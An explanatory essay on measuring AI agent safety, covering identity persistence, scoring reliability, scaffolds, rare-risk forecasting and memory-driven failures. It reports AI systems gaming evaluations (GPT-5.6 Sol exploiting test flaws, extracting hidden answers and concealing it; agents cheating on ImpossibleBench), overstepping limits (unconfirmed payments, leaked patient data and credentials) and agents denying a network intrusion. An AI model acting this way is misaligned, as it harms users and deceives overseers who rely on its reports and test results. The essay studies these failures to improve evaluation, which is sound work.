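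The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for evaluators. After a failure, the user's correction restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", nearly all put Claude first and treated Paul as a label or as somebody else. In another test, when he left Paul's name out of the greeting, none of the ten agents showed visible confusion, and all ten said they were Claude when asked directly.

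The study covers one model and one kind of failure. Unlike the human conversation, the heartbeat checks were automated and contained little about Paul, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Fraile Navarro also revised the coding behind the 1-in-18 figure after coders disagreed, although his original scheme gave a similar contrast of 0 in 18 against 15 in 17. The experiment measured how agents identify themselves, not whether they cause harm.

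The defect could still matter a great deal for safety, because a system prompt often holds rules as well as a name. If the clinic's harness had the same fault, Ada's instruction not to discuss one patient with another would disappear on Friday along with her name, and the transcript might look normal. An evaluator who tested only new sessions would miss the problem.

Asking Ada to recite her rules wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish an agent that has each part of its identity available at some point from one that has all the parts in place when it acts. They propose two scores, calculated over short windows of an agent's activity. The weak score is the share of windows in which every part is active at some step. The strong score is the share in which all the parts are active at the same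 step, so it can't exceed the weak score.

Suppose a window has three steps, with Ada's name in the context at the first, her job at the second and the privacy rule at the third. She could correctly answer a question about each, and the window passes the weak test. But if she opens a patient's file at the second step, she does so without the privacy rule in the context, and the window fails the strong test. Calculating the scores requires a log of the context at every step, which a chat transcript doesn't provide.

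### Which AI did it?

Courts have to decide cases even while philosophers disagree about what persists. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models that probed the contractor's network no longer exist, and every company's agent reports that it stayed within its instructions.

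Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. *Thin* identity ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They think thin identity won't be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. To deter an agent directly, the law has to penalize the same agent that misbehaved.

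Arbel and colleagues propose creating the unit by law. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its official acts would carry a secure digital certificate that leads back to the owners, which would establish thin identity. They rely on incentives to establish thick identity. AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of resources.

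The first half of this seems workable, since companies already act through registered owners and signatures. The second half is a prediction about how AIs will behave in a market that doesn't exist yet. A damages award also deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose and the AIs running it care about losing it.

An A-corp would continue to exist after a change of model, much as a clinic does after a change of receptionist, so a victim could still sue it. But that continuity is little evidence of safety, because an A-corp could keep its name, owners and bank account while replacing every model that had passed a test.

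### What evaluators can test again

To score safety, evaluators need something they can reset to the same starting state and test again, and someone who is accountable for the result. Here is how the candidates compare when the clinic's supplier switches model versions mid-conversation.

| Candidate | After the switch | Can evaluators test it repeatedly? | Who can answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
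| Weights | Different | Yes, from an exact copy | The developer |
| Hardware instance | Perhaps the same machines | Yes, but the result mostly reflects the software | The data centre's operator, for faults in the machines |
| Conversation thread | The same for Chalmers, but not a single mind for Beckmann and Butlin | Only by copying the history and continuing it | Whoever runs the service |
| Persona | The same name, with traits that may differ | Only with stated weights and a stated system prompt | Whoever designed and deployed it |
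| System with its memory | A new deployed system with the old notes | Yes, if someone saved the memory state | The supplier |
| Model family | The same, if both versions belong to it | Only the versions that already exist | The developer |

The weights and the deployed system with a saved memory state pass both tests. Evaluators can test threads and personas only when they specify the system running them, so they should report the model version, the system prompt and the memory state with any score for "Ada". A score for a model family is a forecast about versions that nobody has tested.

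So last month's pass doesn't cover the reply that revealed the appointment. The supplier has since replaced the deployed system that passed, though the patient may reasonably think she was talking to Ada throughout. Evaluators can still rerun the conversation with each version, as investigators would after any leak, to find out whether the switch mattered.

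## What episode scores can show about a model

Even an evaluator who knows exactly which model version and configuration to test sees only episodes. Behaviour in an episode depends partly on the model and partly on the user, the task and luck. Before attributing a score to the model, the evaluator has to work out how much the model contributed to the behaviour. Psychologists studying people have faced the same problem for decades.

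### Traits and situations

Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a single trait can show itself in different acts. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) gives the example of an agreeable person who reassures someone in one situation and compromises in another. Other psychologists doubted that traits explain much, because people's behaviour changes so much from one situation to the next. This dispute is called the *person-situation debate*.

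*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reports research finding that one person's behaviour varies more across contexts than people vary from one another. But people differ in their average behaviour, and later theories treat a trait as a spread of behaviour around a stable level.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate 26 psychological characteristics from three Reddit posts, each from a different community, by each of 1,667 users. Lasting differences between users accounted for 26–28% of the variance. The rest was variation between posts by the same user, which includes measurement error as well as real change.

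Lasting differences between users account for only 27% of the variance in single posts, so one post is poor evidence about its writer. But if someone averaged ten posts per user from different communities, those differences would account for about 79% of the variance in the averages (10 × 0.27 / (1 + 9 × 0.27)). Both sides of the debate therefore had a point, since traits predict single acts badly but long-run averages quite well.

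The debate produced a method that divides behaviour into four parts: the person, the situation, the *interaction* between the two, and noise. If a party makes nearly everyone more talkative, that is an effect of the situation, but if it makes one guest go quiet, that is an interaction.

The same method works for models. Here are made-up rates at which two models leak private information in two kinds of call to a clinic.

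| | Routine calls | Calls from relatives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Model B | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Average | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The overall average leak rate is 4%. Model A's rate is 1 point higher, and the rate for relatives' calls is 2 points higher, so adding both differences to the average gives a predicted rate of 7% for A on relatives' calls. A leaks in 9% of them, and the extra 2 points are the interaction. Noise is the variation in results when evaluators run the same model on the same call again.

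Model B has the better average, but a clinic that gets only routine calls would be safer with A. The interaction is also a lasting fact about A, since evaluators who retested it on relatives' calls would again find roughly 9%. A large interaction therefore shows that a single average describes models badly, not that they lack dispositions.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, found signs of such interactions when they gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks. The answers were stable across repeated runs under neutral conditions, but changed when the prompt described a setting, such as a bar, or an event, such as losing a job. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. The score of AutoGen, an agent framework running on the same model, fell by nearly 20 points in several settings.

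Those are answers to a questionnaire, though, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's self-description can change without much change in its behaviour. Their own experiment is better evidence that something in the weights influences behaviour across situations. In one small model, they found internal features related to five personality traits. Strengthening or weakening these features shifted the model's choices in the expected direction across a separate set of situations.

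### How many situations a test needs

The *generalizability coefficient*, G, estimates how well a test's ranking of models would hold up if evaluators had picked different situations of the same kind. It runs from 0 to 1:

G = Vm / (Vm + Vms/s + Ve/(s r))

Vm is the variance between the models' true averages, Vms is the variance from interactions between models and situations, and Ve is the variance from noise. The test uses s situations and repeats each one r times. The numerator is what evaluators want to measure. The other two terms are errors that shrink as the test grows.

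If Vm = 1, Vms = 9 and Ve = 10, a test with 4 situations and 5 repeats of each has G = 1 / (1 + 2.25 + 0.5), or about 0.27. With 36 situations, G rises to about 0.77. But that test uses nine times as many episodes, so comparing tests of the same size is fairer.

| Situations | Repeats of each | Episodes per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 45 | 180 | 0.30 |
| 36 | 5 | 180 | 0.77 |
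| 180 | 1 | 180 | 0.90 |

Repeats reduce only the noise, while new situations also reduce the interaction error. With 4 situations, no number of repeats could raise G above 0.31. An evaluator who wants to rank models in general should therefore spend most of the budget on new situations. Repeats are more useful to a clinic that wants to know how one model handles one type of call.

The models in the table differ by the same amount in every row. A low G can therefore mean that the test is too narrow, and it is weak evidence that there is nothing stable to measure. G can also be low because the models are about equally safe. Vm is then small, and the models are hard to rank even with a precise test.

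Another limit of G is that a test can be good at ranking models but much worse at showing whether any of them is safe enough. The formula leaves out the variance between situations, because a hard situation lowers every model's score and so doesn't affect the ranking. But a claim such as "this assistant leaks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions" depends heavily on which situations the evaluators picked. For claims like that, the denominator should also include the variance between situations, divided by s. If that variance were 20 in this example, the coefficient for 36 situations would fall from 0.77 to 0.54.

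All of this assumes that the situations are a fair sample of those the evaluators care about. Thirty-six versions of a request to move an appointment would not be a fair sample.

### Sixty thousand answers

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied this kind of analysis to six leading models from February 2026. He preregistered the main study, recording his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The models answered questions from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

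Each model answered in four configurations. In one it received the question directly. The others used *scaffolds*, a common name for harnesses that organise a model's work:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the model may then revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately, and combines the results.

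Even a careful evaluator can attach a score to the wrong model version. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were responses to the sycophancy questions that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. The first figure mostly reflects differences between the benchmarks themselves, since each defines safety in its own way and some are much harder than others. When models received the questions directly, 90.8% of answers to the bias questions counted as safe, compared with 33.8% of answers to the sycophancy questions.

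The interaction between model and benchmark explained 1.9% of the variance, while the model alone explained 1.5%, so which model looked safest depended a lot on what the test was about.

Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for an overall safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from nearly useless to very good for ranking models. Reasonable changes to the analysis also raise the estimate substantially, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with a statistical method that can include Gemini despite its missing answers. Gringras projects that a larger test, with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, would have a G of 0.51.

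An earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a G of 0.000, with an interval up to 0.752, and attributed 19.3% of the variance to the benchmark and 0.4% to the scaffold. It concluded that no overall safety score built from these tests had any reliability. The revised paper makes the weaker claim that the interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on a single overall score. That seems right, because the estimate rests on only five models, too few to establish that the reliability is zero or that it is high.

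### Small averages, large differences

Testing models without scaffolds would be a mistake for three reasons, even though scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variance.

Opposite effects on different models can cancel out when results are combined. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut the share of Claude Opus 4.6's answers that resisted sycophancy from 49.0% to 32.2%, but raised Llama 4's share from 11.0% to 29.8%. Across all five models with valid sycophancy data, the change was only 0.4 percentage points.

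The average also combines scaffolds with different effects. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall safety rate by 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

Finally, almost any factor explains only a small share of the variance when the outcome is yes or no. If half of a model's answers come from a configuration that is safe 80% of the time and half from one that is safe 70% of the time, the configuration explains only about 1.3% of the variance (0.05² / (0.75 × 0.25)). Most users would still care about an extra 10 unsafe answers in every 100. The largest gap between scaffolds for one model on one benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on truthfulness.

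Map-reduce seems to lower scores partly by changing the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and when a model split a question into smaller ones, those usually didn't include the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

In a separate experiment, he gave five models the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Switching to the open-ended form raised the share of answers that resisted sycophancy from 33.7% to 53.3% and the share of safe answers on bias items from 94.3% to 99.2%. It lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 85.4% to 76.2%.

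The question format can even change which model scores higher. On the sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the questions were open-ended. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the scoring method. Still, an evaluator who ran only one version would not know that the other reverses the ranking.

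The study provides much less evidence about dangerous behaviour. Gringras calls bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal "proxy" properties, and he didn't test hacking, help with weapons or deception. His scaffolds had no memory and no access to outside information. His four benchmarks cover few of the situations in which a model might be used, and he chose them to cover distinct safety properties, not at random. These results are a good reason to test the configuration people will use, but they can't show how much a clinic's assistant would differ from its model's average.

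### What 5,000 sessions are worth

The clinic's supplier has a related problem because its 5,000 session records come from only 50 clinics, and sessions at the same clinic share patients, staff and stored notes.

A low violation rate per session can still mean a high overall risk for frequent users. If every session has an independent 1% chance of a privacy violation, a clinic's chance of at least one violation in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The supplier should then expect about 32 of its 50 clinics to be affected.

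Now suppose violations cluster within clinics, so that the correlation between two sessions at the same clinic is 0.1. Like correlated leaks across clinics, this clustering inflates the variance of the estimated overall rate by a factor called the *design effect*. With 100 sessions per clinic, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 5,000 sessions therefore provide about as much information about the overall rate as 5,000 / 10.9, or about 459, independent sessions.

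| | Independent sessions | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 1% | 1% |
| Clinics with a violation in 100 sessions | 63% | about 21% |
| Average violations in each affected clinic | 1.6 | about 5 |
| Equivalent number of independent sessions | 5,000 | 459 |
| Rough 95% interval if the observed rate is 1% | 0.7% to 1.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% |

The figures of 21% and 5 depend on how the risk varies between clinics. They come from assuming that each clinic has its own fixed rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Most clinics then have almost no violations and a few have many, so fewer clinics are affected even though the average is the same.

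Reading more sessions from the same clinics would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, sessions at one clinic can never give more information than 10 independent sessions, however many are read, and the first 100 already give about as much as 9. The supplier would learn far more about the overall rate from ten new clinics than from another 1,000 sessions at the old ones, just as new situations were worth more than repeats with G.

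Laboratory tests can have this problem too. If an evaluator writes 10 descriptions of situations and an auditor model turns each into 20 episodes, the episodes from one description will probably resemble each other. If the correlation between episodes from the same description were 0.1, the 200 episodes would provide about as much information as 69 independent episodes.

A supplier that wants to advise a fifty-first clinic should therefore report how violations were spread across clinics as well as the average. The 63% figure is based on a constant risk per session, so it could be too low if the risk rises as the assistant's memory fills up.

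### After no failures

The true violation rate could be above zero even if the supplier finds no violations. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

If 5,000 independent sessions produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.06%. A supplier that handles a million sessions a year could get this result and still cause about 600 violations a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 3 million sessions without a violation.

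Clustering weakens the bound to about 0.65%, if 459 is the right equivalent number of sessions. But the supplier can't estimate the correlation between violations from data that contain none, so it would have to use an estimate from elsewhere. It can avoid this by counting clinics instead of sessions. If none of 50 independent clinics had a violation in its first 100 sessions, then at 95% confidence no more than about 5.8% of similar clinics would have one in their first 100. This bound is based on 50 observations rather than 5,000, but it doesn't depend on how sessions within a clinic are related.

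Evaluators can learn more if they look beyond whether each episode passed. A model's output is partly random, so a query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. If a system receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

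Most of the danger often comes from the few worst queries, and a small test is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. They measure the elicitation probability of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a harmful answer.
2. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p).
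3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect in deployment.

The line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, say the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.89, so the worst query in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance, far higher than any query in the test.

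Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

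A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different line. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it would fail if attackers invented a new kind of jailbreak or if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

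Someone who has a model's weights can run the same query thousands of times and find a risk that no single episode revealed. This gives people who want to score the model a good reply to the complaint that evaluators see only episodes.

### When evaluators disagree about what counts as success

These calculations also assume that evaluators have scored each episode correctly, but ordinary details of the test setup can distort scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a late 2024 exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the differences to how their programs read the answers and how long the answers could be.

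Gringras had a similar problem while testing commercial agent frameworks. His program looked for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question, so when a model began with "I can determine that", the program recorded "I" as its answer. The error helped create a 48-point gap between two frameworks. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

Fixing a known bug is easier than deciding what an episode means for the score, even when evaluators understand what happened. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, faced this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep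 running.

METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted answers it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to hide what it had done. METR had to decide how to score those attempts, and R&D World reports the results under three different scoring rules.

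| How METR treated cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | over 270 hours |

The model and its behaviour were the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the episodes with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The same ten episodes can therefore put the model's time horizon below, at or above eight hours, depending on how the evaluator scores cheating.

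None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task when it may just have found a quicker way around it. Counting it as success gives the model credit for days of work when it may only have found the answer key. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. That helps explain why the interval is so wide.

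METR's usual rule suits someone who wants to know how much work Sol will do within the rules. It is less suitable for someone worried about the most Sol could do, because a low score may reflect a choice to cheat. METR could close the loopholes and run those tasks again to get a cleaner estimate of capability. But the new runs wouldn't show what Sol does when it can cheat, which is at least as relevant to safety. It is better to record honest successes, failures and cheating as separate outcomes, and report how often each happened.

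## How memory links one session to the next

Counting failures across episodes is simplest when the deployed system is the same in every episode. A system with memory isn't quite the same from one episode to the next, even if its weights stay fixed, because what it stores on Monday can change what it does on Friday.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), consumer assistants usually carry memory between sessions by extracting statements about the user, such as "the user is vegetarian", and copying them into the system prompt of each new conversation.

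Other systems store far more than they give the model. They may keep every message, or condense old messages into summaries, and then retrieve a few items for each new request, often by searching for text with a similar meaning. The model's input in a later session therefore depends on what the system saved, how it summarised that material, and what it retrieved.

### From a clean-up to a payment

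A user asks an AI agent to tidy some files without checking with her first. The agent saves a note that it should not ask for confirmation. In a later session, it sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cases to study how harmless interactions lead to unsafe behaviour. In one case, agents did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. Each agent wrote its own note about the session. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes request, where an agent that looked around would find a reason to ask the user before acting.

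Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never acted without asking. With a note, Sonnet acted without asking in about 80% of episodes, and Opus did so in 49% of coding scenarios and 58% of everyday ones.

Part of the problem is that agents write overly broad notes. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. But agents also apply memories too broadly when they read them. Liang and colleagues gave some agents the raw transcript of the chore, which can't be broader than what the user said. These agents still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of episodes, depending on the model and type of task. Inspecting the notes isn't enough either, since their rated breadth didn't consistently predict unsafe actions.

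Liang and colleagues designed these scenarios to bring out harmful effects, and they tested mostly Claude models on short tasks. The experiments show that one ordinary session can change a later one a great deal, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What each score leaves out

If evaluators test a model only with an empty memory, their score for its weights won't reflect how memory changes its behaviour. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. The agents then did ten legitimate repairs of outdated tests and kept notes on them. With those notes, the models' cheating rates diverged, rising by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for Opus 4.8.

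People who want to score models can reply that this difference is itself a disposition of the weights, and that evaluators should include memories in their tests. PersistBench does this by pairing each question with a fixed set of 4 to 16 memories. Pulipaka and colleagues used it to test 18 models, and one of the tests measured whether irrelevant memories distorted the answers. The failure rate on that test ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. All the models received the same memories, so the weights matter.

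These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, and counted a model as failing if any of three answers failed. More importantly, a fixed set of memories shows how a model uses notes that somebody else supplied, not what the model would have written itself after six months at a clinic.

A score for the episode, by contrast, correctly records that the agent made an unsafe payment but omits the cause. The transcript of the payment session contains the note without the conversation that led to it, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the user had authorised unchecked payments. A reviewer of the clean-up session would find nothing wrong, because the agent did what the user wanted. To understand the failure, a reviewer has to read both sessions and know that the note connects them.

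### Why the Enron emails mislead

Counting an agent's violations over a long run can give a misleading picture of whether memory makes it less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations increased as its memory filled, but emails were also arriving faster and their topics were becoming more sensitive because Enron was approaching collapse. Violations also increased for an agent without memory.

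Comparing the two agents helps, since the one with memory had more violations. But the gap between them can grow only because the agents handle more sensitive emails. If memory causes an extra violation in 10% of sensitive emails, however much it contains, it adds 2 violations in a month with 20 such emails and 20 in a month with 200. To find out whether a fuller memory is riskier, evaluators have to give the agent the same emails at every stage.

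### Frozen memories and fixed probes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues test for what they call *temporal memory contamination*, in which harmless information builds up over many tasks and later causes unsafe behaviour in an unrelated one. In their example, an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from A's records in its reply. No attacker is involved, and saving the notes was part of the assistant's job.

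They divide such a failure into a *precondition*, where the memory contains something that would be unsafe to use in reply to a certain request, a *trigger*, which is a request that leads the system to retrieve it, and a *violation*, where the agent uses it. Their *trigger-probe protocol* keeps the triggers the same and varies the memory:

1. Reset the agent and replay the first L interactions from a stream of emails and other office work, so that its memory fills as it would in use.
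2. Freeze the memory.
3. Run a fixed set of test requests, called probes, without saving the probes or the replies.
4. Run each probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
5. Count a memory-induced violation if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the system retrieved.
6. Repeat with a larger L.

The result is a rate for each L. If 14 of 40 probes produce a memory-induced violation after 1,000 interactions, the rate at L = 1,000 is 0.35. Plotting the rates against L gives an *exposure curve*.

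Freezing the memory keeps earlier probes from affecting later ones. If the system saved every probe, the fortieth would run on a memory that already contained the first 39.

Tracing unsafe content to the retrieved text guards against mistaking chance for an effect of memory. Suppose memory made no difference and each reply independently had a 20% chance of being unsafe. In 16% of pairs (0.2 × 0.8), the reply with memory would still be unsafe and the reply without it safe. Requiring evaluators to find the unsafe content in the retrieved text should remove most of these cases.

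The protocol counts the harm that memory adds but ignores any harm it prevents. For instance, a note saying that a patient's former husband must not learn about her appointments could make a reply safer. But in a check of 855 pairs, human reviewers judged 83 replies unsafe without memory and 177 unsafe with it, so memory made more replies unsafe than it made safe in that sample.

### Rates that rise with exposure

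Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. They ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions.

On the synthetic streams, rates rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material. The rate for short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent items, stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The rates on Enron were lower but also rose, and the designs ranked in the same order.

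The researchers chose each probe because at least one memory design had produced a violation on it in a pilot run, so these rates do not estimate how often deployed assistants cause harm. A random set of ordinary requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The rates are also too high because the judge, another language model, overcounts violations. It labelled 161 of the audited pairs as memory-induced violations, but the human reviewers agreed with only 81 of those labels, and with just 29% of them on the registrar stream. If that proportion held across the whole stream, a reported rate of 0.4 would mean a true rate of about 0.12.

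Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the whole curve by the same amount and so can't create an upward trend. This may not be quite right, because one common error, mistaking a student's own record for somebody else's, can happen only once the memory contains that record. Some of the rise could therefore come from the judge's errors, although probably not all of it.

A fuller memory might be riskier because of what it contains or because of the order in which the agent encountered its contents. To separate the two, the researchers kept L and the probes the same and changed only the order. When they shuffled blocks of 50 interactions, the upward trend largely survived. When they shuffled every interaction individually, the trend weakened for some designs but didn't disappear. It weakened most for MemTree, which arranges memories in a tree as they arrive. Content therefore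 seems to matter more than order.

### Which memory designs are riskier

Comparing the designs suggests that broad retrieval is a large part of the problem. A system that can retrieve anything from the past two years is more likely to pull up the wrong patient's notes than one limited to this morning's messages.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries, which can combine facts that were harmless separately. In one case, an agent had processed two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to different employees, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised her £20,000, a figure no email had mentioned.

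This is a convincing example of how a summary can do harm, but the evidence that summarising raises the overall rate is weaker. One of the fast-rising designs, Long-Term Memory, doesn't summarise at all. Another, Generative Agents, retrieved summaries less often than any other design that makes them.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found a contrasting pattern when it measured how often agents with harmless personal memories complied with harmful requests. In most categories, they complied more often than agents without memory, but the increase was smallest for a design that stores abstract memories and large for designs that store detailed episodes. A summary may therefore make some failures more likely and others less likely, so a design that is safer for one kind of harm may not be safer in general.

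### Credentials and routine chatter

The researchers ran a second test on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer and can access files, the command line and passwords. These agents keep their memory in plain text files, which they read and edit themselves.

A developer might ask such an agent to write a script that checks whether a service is running. The agent saves a note on how to do it. When the developer asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes a password. To detect this without a judge, the researchers planted unique strings as credentials. A program recorded a violation if any of them appeared in the agent's reply, in the files it wrote or in the log of its tool calls.

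The researchers kept the agent's note for each of the 20 probes the same and varied only the amount of surrounding material, by adding up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work by developers. Violation rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. None of the agents flagged the unsafe behaviour.

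GPT-5.4 levelled off at a rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. If each probe ran once, those rates correspond to 2 and 6 probes out of 20, so the difference could be partly luck. Still, it is a reason to doubt that one number could describe how GPT-5.4 behaves with a long memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. Safety instructions may lose influence as the memory grows, or the agent may come to treat handling credentials as normal because so much of the added material concerns configurations and services. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because longer memories also contained more of that material. Adding 20,000 tokens of recipes instead would help show which is right.

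### Long histories and short scripts

AgingBench, a benchmark by Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, applies a similar method to reliability. It treats the memory as something each session updates:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is the dialogue in that session, and U is the procedure that writes the result into memory. The main tests run for 50 sessions, and some tests with added pressure run for 200. At set points, the agent answers questions without changing its memory, and a program checks the answers against a key.

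The benchmark separates several ways in which memory can fail. The table shows three of them for two memory systems, both using GPT-4o-mini.

| By session 50 | Plain retrieval | Memory that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from memory | 0% | 88% |
| Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | 37 points | 16 points |
| Changed facts answered with an old value | 57% | 19% |

Plain retrieval kept everything but increasingly returned wrong or outdated entries. The system that rewrites its memory kept up with changes much better but lost most of the facts. No system was best on every measure.

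Zhu and colleagues can also narrow down where a failure began, which an episode score doesn't do. They test the agent normally, then with perfect retrieval from its own memory, and then with the original passages from the history. Suppose accuracy is 50% normally, 70% with perfect retrieval and 95% with the original passages. Retrieval accounts for 20 points of error, writing to memory for 25, and the model's use of the information for the last 5, so a better model at the reading stage would help this agent little.

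Updating the model can also damage the memory. In some runs, the researchers waited until session 30 and then replaced the model that maintained the memory. In the worst case, the share of stored facts kept by session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than in a matching run without the replacement. The replacement caused no loss in systems based on plain retrieval.

AgingBench measures whether agents remember correctly and doesn't count safety violations. Accurate memory and safety can conflict, because an agent that has forgotten a patient can't leak her records. But forgetting can also be dangerous, for example if the agent forgets that she is allergic to penicillin.

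*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) scores memory failures as safety risks. It has 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks: relying on outdated facts, choosing wrongly between conflicting facts, leaking information to the wrong person, using information after someone has revoked it, and forgetting a rule. Each episode has 5 to 25 turns, and a program scores its full record.

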